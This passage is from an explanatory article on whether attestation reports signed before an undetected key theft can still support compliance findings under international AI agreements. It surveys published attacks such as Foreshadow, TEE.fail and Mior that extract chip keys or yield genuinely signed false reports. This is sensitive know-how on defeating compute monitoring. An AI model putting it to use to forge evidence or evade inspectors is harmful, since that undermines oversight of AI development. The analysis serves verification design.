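# Whether attestation evidence signed before a key compromise was discovered can still be trusted

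## Attestation evidence and the period when a key theft goes unnoticed

Remote attestation lets a computer chip show a distant party what it is and what software it is running. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software loaded on it, puts the result in a short statement called an attestation report, and signs the report with a secret attestation key that it holds. Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider already use these reports to check that the machines run the code they expect. AI governance researchers have proposed that states that agree to limit AI development could also have their AI chips sign reports about the work the chips do. An inspectorate could then read the reports to check that each host state (the state that holds the chips) keeps the agreement.

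Attestation depends on nobody else having the chip's signing key. Someone who copies the key out of the chip can sign reports about software that never ran, and checking the signature won't distinguish those reports from real ones. By the time anybody suspects a theft, the inspectorate may have relied on the key for months or years. How far the older reports can still be trusted is disputed, and the dispute depends on details of how signatures work.

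### Signatures, certificates and revocation

A digital signature is a string of bits, s = Sign(sk, m), that a signer computes from a private key sk and a document m. The signer keeps sk secret and publishes a matching public key pk, so anyone can later run Verify(pk, m, s), which returns true or false. *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, lists two assurances that a signature provides: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) adds that a recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence that the signatory made it. Cryptographers call this non-repudiation, since the signatory can't easily deny the signature later.

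Signature verification takes three inputs: the public key, the document and the signature. It does not check when the document was signed or who was using the key. The document's text can include a date, but whoever holds the private key writes that date, so a thief who signs in June can write January. A valid signature therefore shows which key signed, but it is an assumption that the rightful owner was using the key. Guttman and Ramsdell state this assumption in *Understanding Attestation*. A key counts as uncompromised only if no one but the intended party possesses and can use it, and if that party uses it only in the ways the protocol dictates. They treat this as an axiom and say that their paper offers no evidence that its axioms are true.

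A public key doesn't show who owns it, so a recipient needs a certificate that does. A certification authority, an organisation that recipients already trust, signs this certificate, which contains the owner's name, the public key and a validity period. For attestation keys, the chip maker is usually the certification authority. *RFC 9334*, an attestation architecture from the engineers who write internet standards, gives the example of a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose matching private key is available only inside the device's hardware.

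Revocation is the authority's announcement, before a certificate expires, that nobody should rely on it. The authority can publish a list of revoked certificates or answer queries about individual ones. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives the status of the AI chip maker's device identity certificates in real time. This suits a cloud customer deciding whether to send data to a machine now. An inspectorate reviewing old reports has a harder problem, because knowing that a certificate is revoked today doesn't settle whether its key was still secure when it signed those reports.

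### From signed reports to a compliance finding

Guttman and Ramsdell define an attestation as a signature (or a similar cryptographic code) asserting that a protected region of a processor is under the control of particular code, possibly with other data attached. The recipient compares the fingerprint of that code with a list of approved values. For a real AI chip there is more to go through. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a reference page for its attestation software, the checks cover:

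- whether the certificate chain is valid, unexpired and unrevoked
- whether the signature on the report verifies
- whether the measurements match the reference values
- which driver and firmware versions the chip is running
- whether the report contains the right nonce, an unpredictable number that the recipient sent beforehand.

A forger with the attestation key can write a report that passes all of them, at least until the revocation.

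The nonce is the nearest thing to a date in the exchange. If the inspectorate generates a random nonce on 31 January and the report contains it, the chip must have signed the report on or after that date. RFC 9334 describes this as a rough way of telling time for devices without a trustworthy clock, and notes that many protected environments have only an outside clock, which they can't trust. But the nonce only establishes the earliest time the report could have been signed, so somebody who steals the key in October can find the January nonce in the old files and sign a new report containing it.

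*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches how an inspectorate could use attestation reports to reach a conclusion about a country. When the host state's engineers load a job onto a cluster, they declare whether it is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the model and data will sit. System software on the chips then checks the declaration against the code and the data moving through the machine, and checks that the model meets the agreed rules. The chips sign a certificate of the result, which is in effect a more detailed attestation report. This procedure covers the accuracy of the reports, but the inspectorate also has to know that the host state hasn't secretly deleted an unfavourable one. The chips could therefore keep a secure count of the reports they have produced, or the inspectorate could add up the computing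 time in the reports and compare it with what the known chips can deliver in a month.

If the evidence is consistent, the inspectorate records a finding, for instance that no prohibited training took place at a site in March. Baker and colleagues note that a limited version of the signed certificates already exists as open-source software, but that recognising deliberately disguised models and data remains a challenge.

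They are also pessimistic about the security of the present and next generation of AI chips. MIRI's *Summary*, an overview of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of advanced AI, similarly warns that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key. A state under inspection would be among the best-resourced attackers. The warning concerns reports of a chip's location, but an attacker with the key could sign other reports too.

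### The interval nobody sees

The problem of signatures from the period before a theft comes to light is older than attestation. Just and van Oorschot (1999), in *Addressing the Problem of Undetected Signature Key Compromise*, presented their paper as the first study of it, and they divided the life of a compromise into six moments:

- t0: someone other than the owner obtains the private key
- t1: the owner suspects it
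- t2: the owner reports it
- t3: the certification authority receives the report
- t4: the authority publishes the revocation
- t5: a given user learns of it (different users may do so at different times).

The order is t0 ≤ t1 < t2 ≤ t3 < t4 ≤ t5. The revocation process runs from t2 onwards, and good procedures can shorten it; the paper mentions a rule that the authority publish within 12 hours. Such procedures cannot shorten the compromise window, from t0 to t1, because there is nothing yet to report. An owner may first suspect a theft from access records, or only when somebody asks about a message the owner never signed. In the worst case, the owner never finds out, and forgery can continue at least until the certificate expires.

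Suppose a dispute arises after t1 over a signature from around the time of the theft. According to Just and van Oorschot, it is hard to tell whether the signature was forged or the owner signed and now wants to disown it, either by inventing a theft or by claiming that a real one happened earlier than it did. An adjudicator may have only the revocation record as evidence. An honest victim may not know when the theft happened, so holding the owner to every signature would be unfair, but letting the owner disown signatures would be unfair to the people who relied on them.

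A timestamp from a third party helps less than one might hope. It can show that a signature existed at some time ts, and so whether ts comes before the revocation. The adjudicator needs to know whether ts comes before t0, and t0 is the unknown. Just and van Oorschot conclude that timestamps are necessary but not sufficient. (Their own remedy was a second, independent check at the time of signing.)

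Just and van Oorschot had in mind an owner who wants to keep the key safe, which may not be true of attestation. An attestation key sits inside a chip in the host state's data centre, and RFC 9334 notes that in many cases the device's owner must not be able to extract the key, to prevent forged evidence. The party best placed to steal the key may therefore be the host state, which would then have every reason to keep the theft from being discovered. A thief could also copy the key and leave the chip in place, so there would be no missing device to notice, which is how Just and van Oorschot expected owners to detect the theft of a hardware token.

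A state can also deny genuine evidence. If a genuine attestation report shows a forbidden training run, the host state can call it a forgery by a hostile power once the public knows that keys of that type can leak. The signature alone can't refute that claim.

### A stolen key, a flawed chip and a broken algorithm

Just and van Oorschot list several ways a key can be compromised, including a bribed administrator, a poor random number generator and a mathematical attack on the signature scheme. For attestation, a useful way to sort these causes is by how many reports each puts in doubt.

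The narrowest case is the theft of one key, for example by an insider with access to one chip. If every chip has its own key, the theft affects only that chip's reports, and the open question is when the thief copied the key.

A flaw in a whole chip model is worse, because every chip of that model was open to key extraction from the day it left the factory, whether or not anyone exploited it. Guttman and Ramsdell conceded in a footnote that Foreshadow, a published attack on Intel's SGX, had falsified one of their axioms. Baker and colleagues write that manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws but typically can't fix hardware flaws after production, and they estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The inspectorate usually knows that such a weakness began at delivery, but this is easy to confuse with knowing when someone first exploited it.

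An attacker who exploits a weakness in the signature algorithm doesn't need access to the chip. They may be able to work out private keys from public ones, or forge signatures directly, for every key of that type, which could include the chip maker's own certification keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. No production system is affected so far.

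In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The US government's newer post-quantum standards are not affected. The companies named no algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether the signatures on attestation reports are affected. Because the flaws have always existed, an inspectorate would need to know when someone was first able to exploit them. The companies are the only known discoverers, and they are withholding the exact timeline of their discoveries. If someone else found the flaws earlier and kept quiet, they certainly wouldn't reveal the date.

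### Three questions that are easy to run together

When a key falls under suspicion, people tend to ask whether "the evidence is still valid", which combines at least three separate questions. The first is whether the signature on a report is valid, which depends on mathematics and the rules for certificates. The second is whether the inspectorate's finding for that month still holds, which is a judgement based on everything the inspectorate knows. The third is whether the host state broke the agreement, which depends on what happened in its data centres.

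Whether a report is genuine, whether the host state broke the rules, and whether a finding stands are separate questions. The host state can train a forbidden model on chips the inspectorate doesn't know about while the report it submits is genuine. An official might also forge a report when nothing forbidden took place, for example to hide the gap left by a broken chip. If a report can no longer be used as evidence, a finding can still stand if enough other evidence supports it.

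An inspectorate would normally have evidence besides attestation reports. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include on-chip verification, and all four also include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements from outside the chip. One draft treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also lists on-chip mechanisms as one means among several. How much a given finding relied on attestation reports would depend on how the inspectorate combined its sources, and an agreement could leave that vague.

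Technical work tends to separate evidence from judgement. RFC 9334 calls what the device signs "evidence" and what the checking party concludes from it an "attestation result". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic of AI clusters. It treats these records as raw evidence of computing and leaves correctness and compliance to a later step.

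Inconclusive evidence doesn't require a verdict. Baker and colleagues set out escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation of the suspicious site, then more intrusive inspection and, in extreme cases, a shutdown of the clusters. Partial penalties are also an option. These responses were designed for suspicions about current conduct, and they work less well when the doubt concerns a month two years ago, because inspectors can no longer observe what the site was doing then.

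### Thirty monthly reports

In a hypothetical case, a host state runs one monitored site, and for simplicity a single attestation key signs for the whole site. On the last day of every month, from January of year 1 to June of year 3, the site produces a report that shows only permitted work. The inspectorate has recorded a finding of compliance for each of the 30 reports.

From report 13 onwards, the parties added two safeguards. On the day each report was signed, a timestamping authority issued a timestamp token, which binds the report's hash (a short digital fingerprint) to a time. Each report was also entered in a transparency log, a public append-only record that others can check for entries its operator has removed or altered. Reports 1 to 12 have neither safeguard, and no record independent of the host state shows that the files now bearing year 1 dates existed in year 1.

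On 1 July of year 3, researchers publish a method for extracting attestation keys from this model of chip. The chip maker revokes the key on 15 July. Evidence found later suggests that someone had the key as early as 1 October of year 2. The chips had the flaw when they were delivered, before the first report.

| Reports | Dates they carry | Independent proof of date | Position relative to 1 October of year 2 |
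|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | January to December, year 1 | None | Earlier, if the dates are true |
| 13–21 | January to September, year 2 | Timestamp and log entry | Provably earlier |
| 22–30 | October, year 2 to June, year 3 | Timestamp and log entry | Later |

In Just and van Oorschot's terms, t1 is 1 July of year 3 and t4 is 15 July. All 30 reports carry dates before either, so comparing them with the revocation date would not flag any of them. However, t0, the date of the theft, is uncertain. If the theft happened on 1 October, the compromise window lasted nine months and includes reports 22 to 30. Reports 1 to 12 would also be in doubt, because the thief could have written them after the theft and backdated them. But 1 October is only the earliest date the evidence so far suggests. Someone may have found the flaw soon after delivery and kept quiet, in which case the window covers all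 30 reports.

There are four main views on what the inspectorate should do. The strictest is that it should reject every report the key ever signed, because the chips were open to extraction all along. A more lenient view is that it should pick a cut-off date and keep the reports that provably existed before then. A third is that it should stop treating the signature as decisive and judge each month by independent evidence, such as power records or inspectors' notes. The fourth is that it should leave the findings in place until somebody shows that the host state violated the agreement.

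## What Foreshadow and later key extractions did to attestation evidence

In the thirty-report example, the chips had a flaw from the day of delivery, and nobody published it for two and a half years. Something similar has happened with Intel's processors. An attack called Foreshadow targeted SGX (Software Guard Extensions), a feature that lets a program run inside an enclave, a region of memory that the rest of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read. One of the enclaves Intel supplies, the quoting enclave, holds the attestation key and signs the reports.

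In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted the SGX attestation key with software alone, and the basic attack doesn't always require control of the operating system. They then used the key to sign reports about code they were running outside SGX, and a remote party accepted these reports as proof of a genuine enclave.

### From first shipment to publication

Intel confirmed that Foreshadow works on every SGX-enabled Core processor of the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations. Skylake came first, and Intel sold the earliest batch with SGX disabled. Intel's *Product Change Notification* (2015) projected that revised chips would reach customers from 26 October 2015, and TechSpot reported that these would have SGX enabled. The dates that matter are:

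- 26 October 2015: the first vulnerable chips ship
- 3 January 2018: researchers at KU Leuven report the flaw to Intel
- 23 January 2018: a second team, working independently, reports the same flaw
- August 2018: both teams publish.

So customers had vulnerable chips for 800 days before Intel received a report of the flaw, and for nearly 34 months before the public knew. In Just and van Oorschot's notation, t0 (the moment a chip's key was stolen) could be any day from the chip's delivery onwards, or never. Intel knew about the flaw for the last seven months, but the people relying on attestation reports didn't, so a verifier who accepted one in March 2018 would have had no reason to hesitate.

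Others may have found the flaw earlier. Two teams reported it within three weeks of each other, which suggests that any capable group looking in the right place could have found it. Van Bulck and colleagues write that a victim is unlikely to detect the attack, because it leaves no traces in typical log files and an attacker with administrator rights could alter the logs anyway. Dating a theft therefore requires evidence from outside the machine.

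### How one stolen key casts doubt on a million chips

Intel designed SGX's original signatures to protect the privacy of computer owners. An ordinary certificate would have given each chip a permanent identity, and services could have compared records to track a machine. Intel instead used a group signature scheme called EPID (Enhanced Privacy ID). Each chip i in a group has its own private key sk_i, but the whole group shares a single public key gpk. A chip computes s = Sign(sk_i, m), and Verify(gpk, m, s) returns true whichever member signed. The signatures don't reveal which chip made them or whether two of them came from the same chip, a property called unlinkability.

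Suppose a thief copies one key from a group of a million chips. The other 999,999 keys are still secret, but a verifier can't tell which signatures are the thief's, so any report from the group could be a forgery. This is why Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all of SGX.

A forger can deceive an inspectorate without breaking any of the chips it monitors. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of attacks on SGX, used Foreshadow to extract the attestation keys from an unpatched Skylake laptop processor. It then used those keys to sign reports for PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player that relies on SGX to guard the keys that unlock discs. The server that hands out the disc keys couldn't distinguish the forged reports from a real enclave's. Foreshadow had been public for years, but PowerDVD's makers still accepted unpatched machines because they couldn't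 expect customers to keep installing firmware updates.

Two of EPID's designers at Intel, Brickell and Li, describe two ways to revoke a compromised device. If the stolen key becomes public, the revocation manager can list the key itself. Otherwise, the manager can list a signature that the suspect device made, which excludes the device without revealing its key. A verifier who has the key can also check whether it made a given signature, which helps in assessing old evidence. But the manager needs either the stolen key or a signature suspected of coming from it. A state that kept the key secret and forged one report a month, each resembling the genuine ones, would leave the manager little basis for using either method.

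Per-chip certificates identify the chip whose key signed a report. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes Intel's newer scheme, in which the quoting enclave signs with an attestation key certified by a processor-specific key. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's certificates are unique to both a chip and a firmware version. An inspectorate could then register the chips at a site and reject reports from any others, so an attacker could no longer forge reports using a laptop bought from a shop. It could also disregard one chip's reports and keep the rest.

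The register helps less after a flaw like Foreshadow, because the inspectorate doesn't know which of the registered keys, if any, somebody took.

### Extractions since 2018

Researchers have repeatedly broken attestation since Foreshadow. Most of the recent attacks target Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which do for a whole virtual machine what SGX does for a single program. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, like the ones cloud customers rent, and a hypervisor is the software that runs many of them on one server.

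| Attack | Made public | Access and cost | Chips | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | Software only | Intel Skylake and Kaby Lake | SGX attestation keys |
| SGAxe | June 2020 | Software only | Intel processors with SGX | SGX attestation keys |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical access, under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | An SGX signing key |
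| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access, about $1,000, about 15 minutes | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6 | Keys for SGX and TDX reports |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | Software only, with control of the server and its firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | The chip's root secret |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access, $159 of parts | Intel servers with TDX | No key, but genuine signatures on false reports |
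| Mior | November 2026 | Control of hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | AMD EPYC Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly | No key, but genuine signatures on false reports |

SGAxe came after two years of patches. *CacheOut*, the website of the team behind it, describes breaching enclaves with all of Intel's countermeasures against such leaks switched on, then extracting attestation keys. The Hacker News (2020) quotes their conclusion that outputs supposedly produced by enclaves on such a machine "cannot be trusted for correctness". Intel could still fix the flaw with microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. (Not every announcement has held up as well. In August 2024 a researcher said he had extracted SGX's root keys, but Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* notes that the keys were still encrypted and that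 only end-of-life chips were affected.)

WireTap and TEE.fail are physical attacks that no microcode update can prevent. The TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it verified at UpToDate, Intel's highest trust level. The cost and time figures for these attacks come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer who works with TEEs.

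The chip makers don't regard this as a defect. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Xeon generations and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD takes the same position. The engineer's post explains that a cloud customer may accept this because a large data centre has armed guards, biometric access control and constant surveillance, so a stranger can't walk in and attach equipment to a server. In an agreement between states, however, the host state may employ the guards. Intel and AMD therefore leave out of scope physical attacks by the host state, the attacker that an inspectorate would worry about most.

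The post also describes a way to obtain signing keys without an attack. Its author argues that Intel and AMD probably keep the root key material for the chips they make, and that a government could legally compel them to hand over the signing keys for particular machines, though he calls this speculative. If this is possible, a host state accused on the basis of its own chips' reports could argue that the chip maker's government might have forged them.

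### AI accelerators

None of these attacks extracted a key from an AI accelerator. But Nvidia's GPUs don't attest on their own. Their confidential mode requires pairing them with a processor that has a similar mode, as *C8s* (2026) explains. The paper describes a system that checks the two sets of evidence together.

The TEE.fail team attacked the processor's side of this pair. They wrote on the attack's website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that extracted attestation keys can also compromise Nvidia's confidential mode and let an attacker run AI workloads with no protection. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, they "borrowed" a valid report from another Nvidia GPU, and the problem affects the H100, H200, B100 and B200. The GPU's signature in such a case is genuine, but the GPU that produced it is not doing the work.

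An inspectorate that relies on GPU reports has to consider whether keys were compromised on either the GPU or the host processor. A key stolen from the processor in year 2 would weaken the GPU evidence from that machine, even if every GPU key were still safe.

### A root secret, and forgeries without a theft

AMD's 2026 case resembles Foreshadow in how long the flaw had existed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret of an EPYC Milan server processor, from which the chip derives all its versioned attestation keys. An attacker with this secret can sign valid reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw. The attack starts from a weakness that AMD had acknowledged in a 2021 security bulletin without giving technical details. Nobody had publicly shown that it was exploitable. The weakness is in code that AMD builds permanently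 into the chip during manufacture, so it was there from the start.

For these chips, the public record contains at least three possible starting points for the compromise window: the chip's delivery, the 2021 bulletin from which attackers could learn where to look, and the 2026 paper. An inspectorate that chose the paper's date would be assuming that no state had already done what two academics did, despite having had more than four years since the bulletin.

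DDRop and Mior differ from key extractions because the key never leaves the chip. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a TDX server issue a valid report for their own virtual machine, with a legitimate workload's measurement in place of the machine's own. Mior does much the same on AMD. In one test, a malicious virtual machine's reports described a harmless software image (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

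This matters for old evidence because most remedies assume that somebody stole a key at some time t0. With Mior there is no t0, because the right chip signs the report. A timestamp would correctly record when it signed, but the inspectorate would need to know whether the host state had tampered with the server that month. Revoking the key would stop the inspectorate from relying on the false reports, but it wouldn't identify them. It does help the inspectorate that the attacker has to keep using the machine, whereas a copied key works anywhere.

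Windows Report's *Test attack exposes Intel SGX security vulnerabilities* noted that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting SGAxe in real attacks, and none of the other disclosures reports a malicious forger. The lack of reported attacks is some comfort for ordinary cloud customers, because criminals tend to reuse a method that works until someone notices. But it is only weak evidence against forgery by a state that needs one forged report a month and has every reason to be careful.

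### What TCB recovery repairs

After an attack that software can fix, the chip maker carries out a TCB recovery. The TCB, or trusted computing base, is the hardware and firmware that must work correctly for a report to be reliable. Intel writes new microcode, computer makers include it in an update to the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), and owners install it. A patched chip then reports a higher security version number, and Intel issues it new attestation credentials. According to the security company Anjuna, machines without the patch couldn't get the new keys after Foreshadow. Intel also changes its reference data so that verification flags a report with the old number as out of date.

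All of this takes time. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined six SGX vulnerabilities and found that computer makers took almost two months to release their updates. It also gives the dates for a flaw that exposed enclave signing keys:

- 5 December 2021: researchers privately tell Intel
- 9 August 2022: the flaw becomes public, along with code to exploit it
- 29 November 2022: TCB recovery, which Intel had first planned for March 2023.

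The recovery came 359 days after the report and 112 days after publication. Intel's verification service may keep accepting unpatched machines in the meantime to give vendors time to update. During those 112 days, anyone could read how to extract the keys, and a passing result didn't show that a machine had the patch.

Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its users' transactions private, was one of the systems compromised. The researchers bought a vulnerable computer, used it to join the network, and extracted the master key that decrypts the private transactions, including old ones. They write that nobody can know for certain whether someone had tried this before them. The network's developers estimated that 4% of registered machines were potentially vulnerable, but that estimate leaves out anyone who deliberately avoided leaving a registration record.

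AMD builds the version number into the key itself. Shen and Qin describe the design, which in simplified form works as follows. The chip starts from a root secret S₂₅₅ and applies a one-way hash function H again and again:

S₂₅₄ = H(S₂₅₅), S₂₅₃ = H(S₂₅₄), and in general Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ).

A chip running firmware version v derives its signing key from Sᵥ. Because H is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, someone who has S₅ can compute S₄ and S₃ but not S₆. If a thief copies S₅ and the owner then updates the firmware to version 6, the thief can't sign version 6 reports. (This protection fails if the thief gets S₂₅₅, as Shen and Qin did.)

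Each secret in the chain can be used to compute the one before it, which is a problem for an inspectorate checking past reports. A thief who copies S₆ can compute S₅ and sign reports that seem to come from before the update. AMD designed the chain this way so that a chip can still attest as an older version.

Suppose the site in the thirty-report example had moved from version 5 to version 6 at the end of year 1, and somebody copied S₆ on 1 October of year 2. Reports 1 to 12 carry version 5 and predate the theft, but the thief could still forge replacements for all twelve. A report's version number is therefore no evidence that the report is old.

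According to *EnclaveX*, Nvidia's scheme also ties the attestation key to what the GPU measures at startup, and a permanent device identity key certifies the attestation key. Someone with the permanent key could presumably certify attestation keys for any version, past or present.

TCB recovery restores confidence in reports that chips sign after the patch. For earlier reports, it shows only that the chips were vulnerable at the time of signing, which doesn't help a verifier distinguish honest reports from forgeries.

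### The same report can pass and then fail

The mathematical check on a signature gives the same answer forever. The rest of verification doesn't, because it depends on reference data that the chip maker keeps changing. One can write the whole check as

result = Check(R, D, t),

where R is the report, D is the reference data (revocation lists, minimum firmware versions and so on), and t is the date on which the verifier treats the check as taking place.

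The aftermath of TEE.fail shows how much D matters. The researchers had set up a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine SGX attestation key. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists and asked everyone who verifies SGX or TDX reports to fetch a copy issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. Reports from the bot should fail verification against the new list. But the bot came with a sample verification tool that contained a saved copy of the older list, and Intel warned that the fake reports would still pass in that tool.

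AMD gives verifiers a minimum version and the date the fix became available. For a flaw in how its processors set up memory protection, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* sets a minimum firmware version of 0x1C (28 in decimal) for EPYC 9004 processors, with a release date of 15 December 2025. A hypothetical genuine report from one of these processors on 30 November 2025, showing version 0x1B, would have met any minimum up to 0x1B then but would fail the new one. The host state could not have installed the fix by that date because it wasn't available yet.

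| Report | Older reference data | Newer reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Fake report from the TEE.fail bot | Passes | Fails |
| Genuine report from the same chip, before the researchers took its key | Passes | Fails |
| Genuine EPYC 9004 report of 30 November 2025, version 0x1B | Passes | Fails |

The verifier accepts the forgery if it uses the older data, but the newer data makes it reject genuine reports along with the forgery. Rejecting every report signed with the revoked key may still be the right policy (the next view, hard revocation, holds that it is), but that is a decision about risk, since the failed check doesn't show that a particular report is false.

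Intel's open-source verification library, at least in its releases up to 2025, lets the calling program supply the reference data and a past date, through an input named expiration_check_date. The library uses that date to decide whether the certificates and lists have expired. An inspectorate that saved the data from January could therefore rerun January's check. The rerun would show an auditor whether the inspectorate followed its own procedure, but it would also accept any forgery that passed in January.

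Changing t doesn't show whether the key was still secure on that day. The library can only apply a theft date that someone else has already established.

AMD's release dates help show whether a host state was slow to patch. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns a physical attack that AMD considers out of scope but fixed anyway. AMD released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 and published the flaw on 11 August 2026. A marker in the attestation report, called a platform info bit, shows whether a machine has the fix. On one processor family, AMD didn't raise the bootloader's version number for this fix, so a verifier who checks only that number can't tell whether the fix is installed. If a report from February 2026 lacks the marker, the host state hadn't installed an available update, but it would be harsh to treat that as suspicious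 because AMD hadn't yet announced the flaw.

Nvidia's online service responds in real time, so an inspectorate that wanted proof of a certificate's status in March would be safest requesting it in March and saving the response.

### Reports that verifiers had already accepted

The chip makers' notices about these attacks contain no guidance on reports that verifiers accepted before disclosure. In its revocation notice, Intel explains how to make the bot's reports fail from then on and invites anyone who suspects malicious use of a key to report it. Intel doesn't ask verifiers to review earlier decisions or give a date from which they should distrust the key. AMD lists fixed versions in its bulletins but doesn't mention earlier reports. When Shen and Qin told AMD about the root secret, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends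 on a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed.

In the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a user named Elod asked what recovery Intel supports after a processor's certification key leaks, how long that recovery takes, and when verifiers will start to reject material signed with the key.

Intel's proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, described in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, would make the problem worse. The operator of a data centre signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If the owner later resets the processor to its factory state, the processor gets a new identity and the old endorsements become invalid. Forged reports under the old identity would then fail against the current endorsements, but so would genuine reports from before the reset, unless the inspectorate had kept the old endorsements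 and was willing to keep using them.

The silence probably reflects how customers use attestation. A company checks a report, decides whether to send its data to the machine, and rarely needs the report again. If the report was false, reassessing it won't recover the data already sent. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* comes closest to giving advice about the past, telling Secret Network's users to assume that the confidentiality of their old transactions was no longer guaranteed. An inspectorate is unusual because its findings continue to rely on reports for years. It would have to write its own rule for old reports, since no chip maker has supplied one.

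## The view that everything the key signed must be rejected

If an inspectorate has good reason to think that somebody copied an attestation key, but nobody can say when, the simplest rule it could adopt is to reject every report signed with that key, including reports it accepted years ago.

If nobody knows when the key was stolen, any of its signatures could be the thief's. On this view, whoever wants to use a signed report should bear the risk that it is forged. A host state that wants to show that it complied in a given month can offer other evidence. An inspectorate that accepts a forged report may miss a forbidden training run and never find out, whereas rejecting a genuine one leaves a gap in the record and perhaps requires an extra inspection.

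The rule also avoids a dispute about when the key was stolen. Most of the evidence in that dispute would be in the host state's own data centre.

### Checking a certificate as of today

Ordinary certificate checking already tends to reject everything signed by a key whose certificate has been revoked. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard also known as RFC 5280, describes how software checks each certificate in a chain. The software confirms that the signature verifies, that today falls within the validity period, and that "at the current time, the certificate is not revoked". Software may also support checking as of a past date, but the standard doesn't require it. A program that follows only the basic steps will therefore reject a two-year-old report if the chip maker revoked the certificate this morning.

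At least one attestation design applies the same rule to stored evidence. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running security audits of a company's secret source code inside a protected enclave. The enclave's attestation report serves as a certificate of the result, which customers can check repeatedly without seeing the code. If a vulnerability leads the chip maker to revoke the version of the platform that issued the certificate, the certificate fails and the company has to rerun the audit on a repaired machine.

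Rejecting everything the key signed is a sensible rule for an audit, because the source code still exists and a second run takes only some computing time. But if an inspectorate discards a site's report for March of year 1, the site can't produce a replacement, because that month can't be rerun.

Login devices such as security keys are a similar case. A forum post, *MDS Validations during Authentication*, describes how a website could respond to the leak of a device model's attestation key by finding and revoking every registered device of that model. This goes further than the chip makers' notices, which don't ask anyone to revisit earlier decisions. But this remedy, too, is concerned with future logins, since users can register another device.

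RFC 5280's basic check supports the strict view less than it may seem to, because the RFC is mainly about whether to rely on a certificate now. Applied literally to an archive, the check would also reject every report once its certificate expired, even if nobody had ever stolen a key.

### Hard revocation

A more deliberate version of the rule comes from research on malicious software. In 2015 Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, in *Certified PUP*, studied Authenticode, Microsoft's system for signing Windows programs. A publisher signs a program and can also add a timestamp from a timestamping authority. The researchers tested what Windows does when a certification authority later revokes the publisher's certificate. Without a timestamp, the program stops validating, even if the publisher signed it long before the revocation. With a timestamp, Windows compares two dates and accepts the program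 if

t_ts < t_rev,

where t_ts is the time of the timestamp and t_rev is the revocation date. Malware that its makers had timestamped early enough therefore kept validating after the authority had revoked the certificate. This mattered in practice: of the 142,513 signed samples of malicious or unwanted software in the study, 42% had timestamps.

Kotzias and colleagues point out that the Windows rule seems to assume an honest publisher whose key somebody stole. Programs signed before the theft are then fine, so it makes sense to use a soft revocation, which leaves them valid. This reasoning fails when the publisher is the criminal. Someone who obtains a certificate in order to sign malware can sign and timestamp a large stock of it before releasing any, and all of it will remain valid after a soft revocation.

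Their remedy was hard revocation, in which the certification authority sets t_rev to t_i, the date it issued the certificate. A valid timestamp can't be earlier than t_i, so no program passes the test. This works with the existing format of revocation lists, but it hides the date the authority discovered the problem. RFC 5280 also advises against dating a revocation earlier than the issue dates of lists the authority has already published, and it provides a separate field, the invalidity date, for an earlier compromise. An inspectorate that wanted hard revocation would do well to publish the discovery date separately, because a chip maker might prefer not to disclose it.

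The certification authority has to decide whether the publisher's key was stolen or the publisher can't be trusted. Authorities in the study recorded this distinction poorly. They gave a reason for only 53% of revocations, and the reason was often key compromise when the certificate's owner was actually signing malware.

The host state could have stolen the attestation key or been the victim of the theft. Hard revocation fits well if the host state was the thief. But Kotzias and colleagues had malware signed with the certificates they wanted revoked, whereas an inspectorate may have no evidence against the host state except that its chips turned out to be breakable.

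### Nikon's photographs

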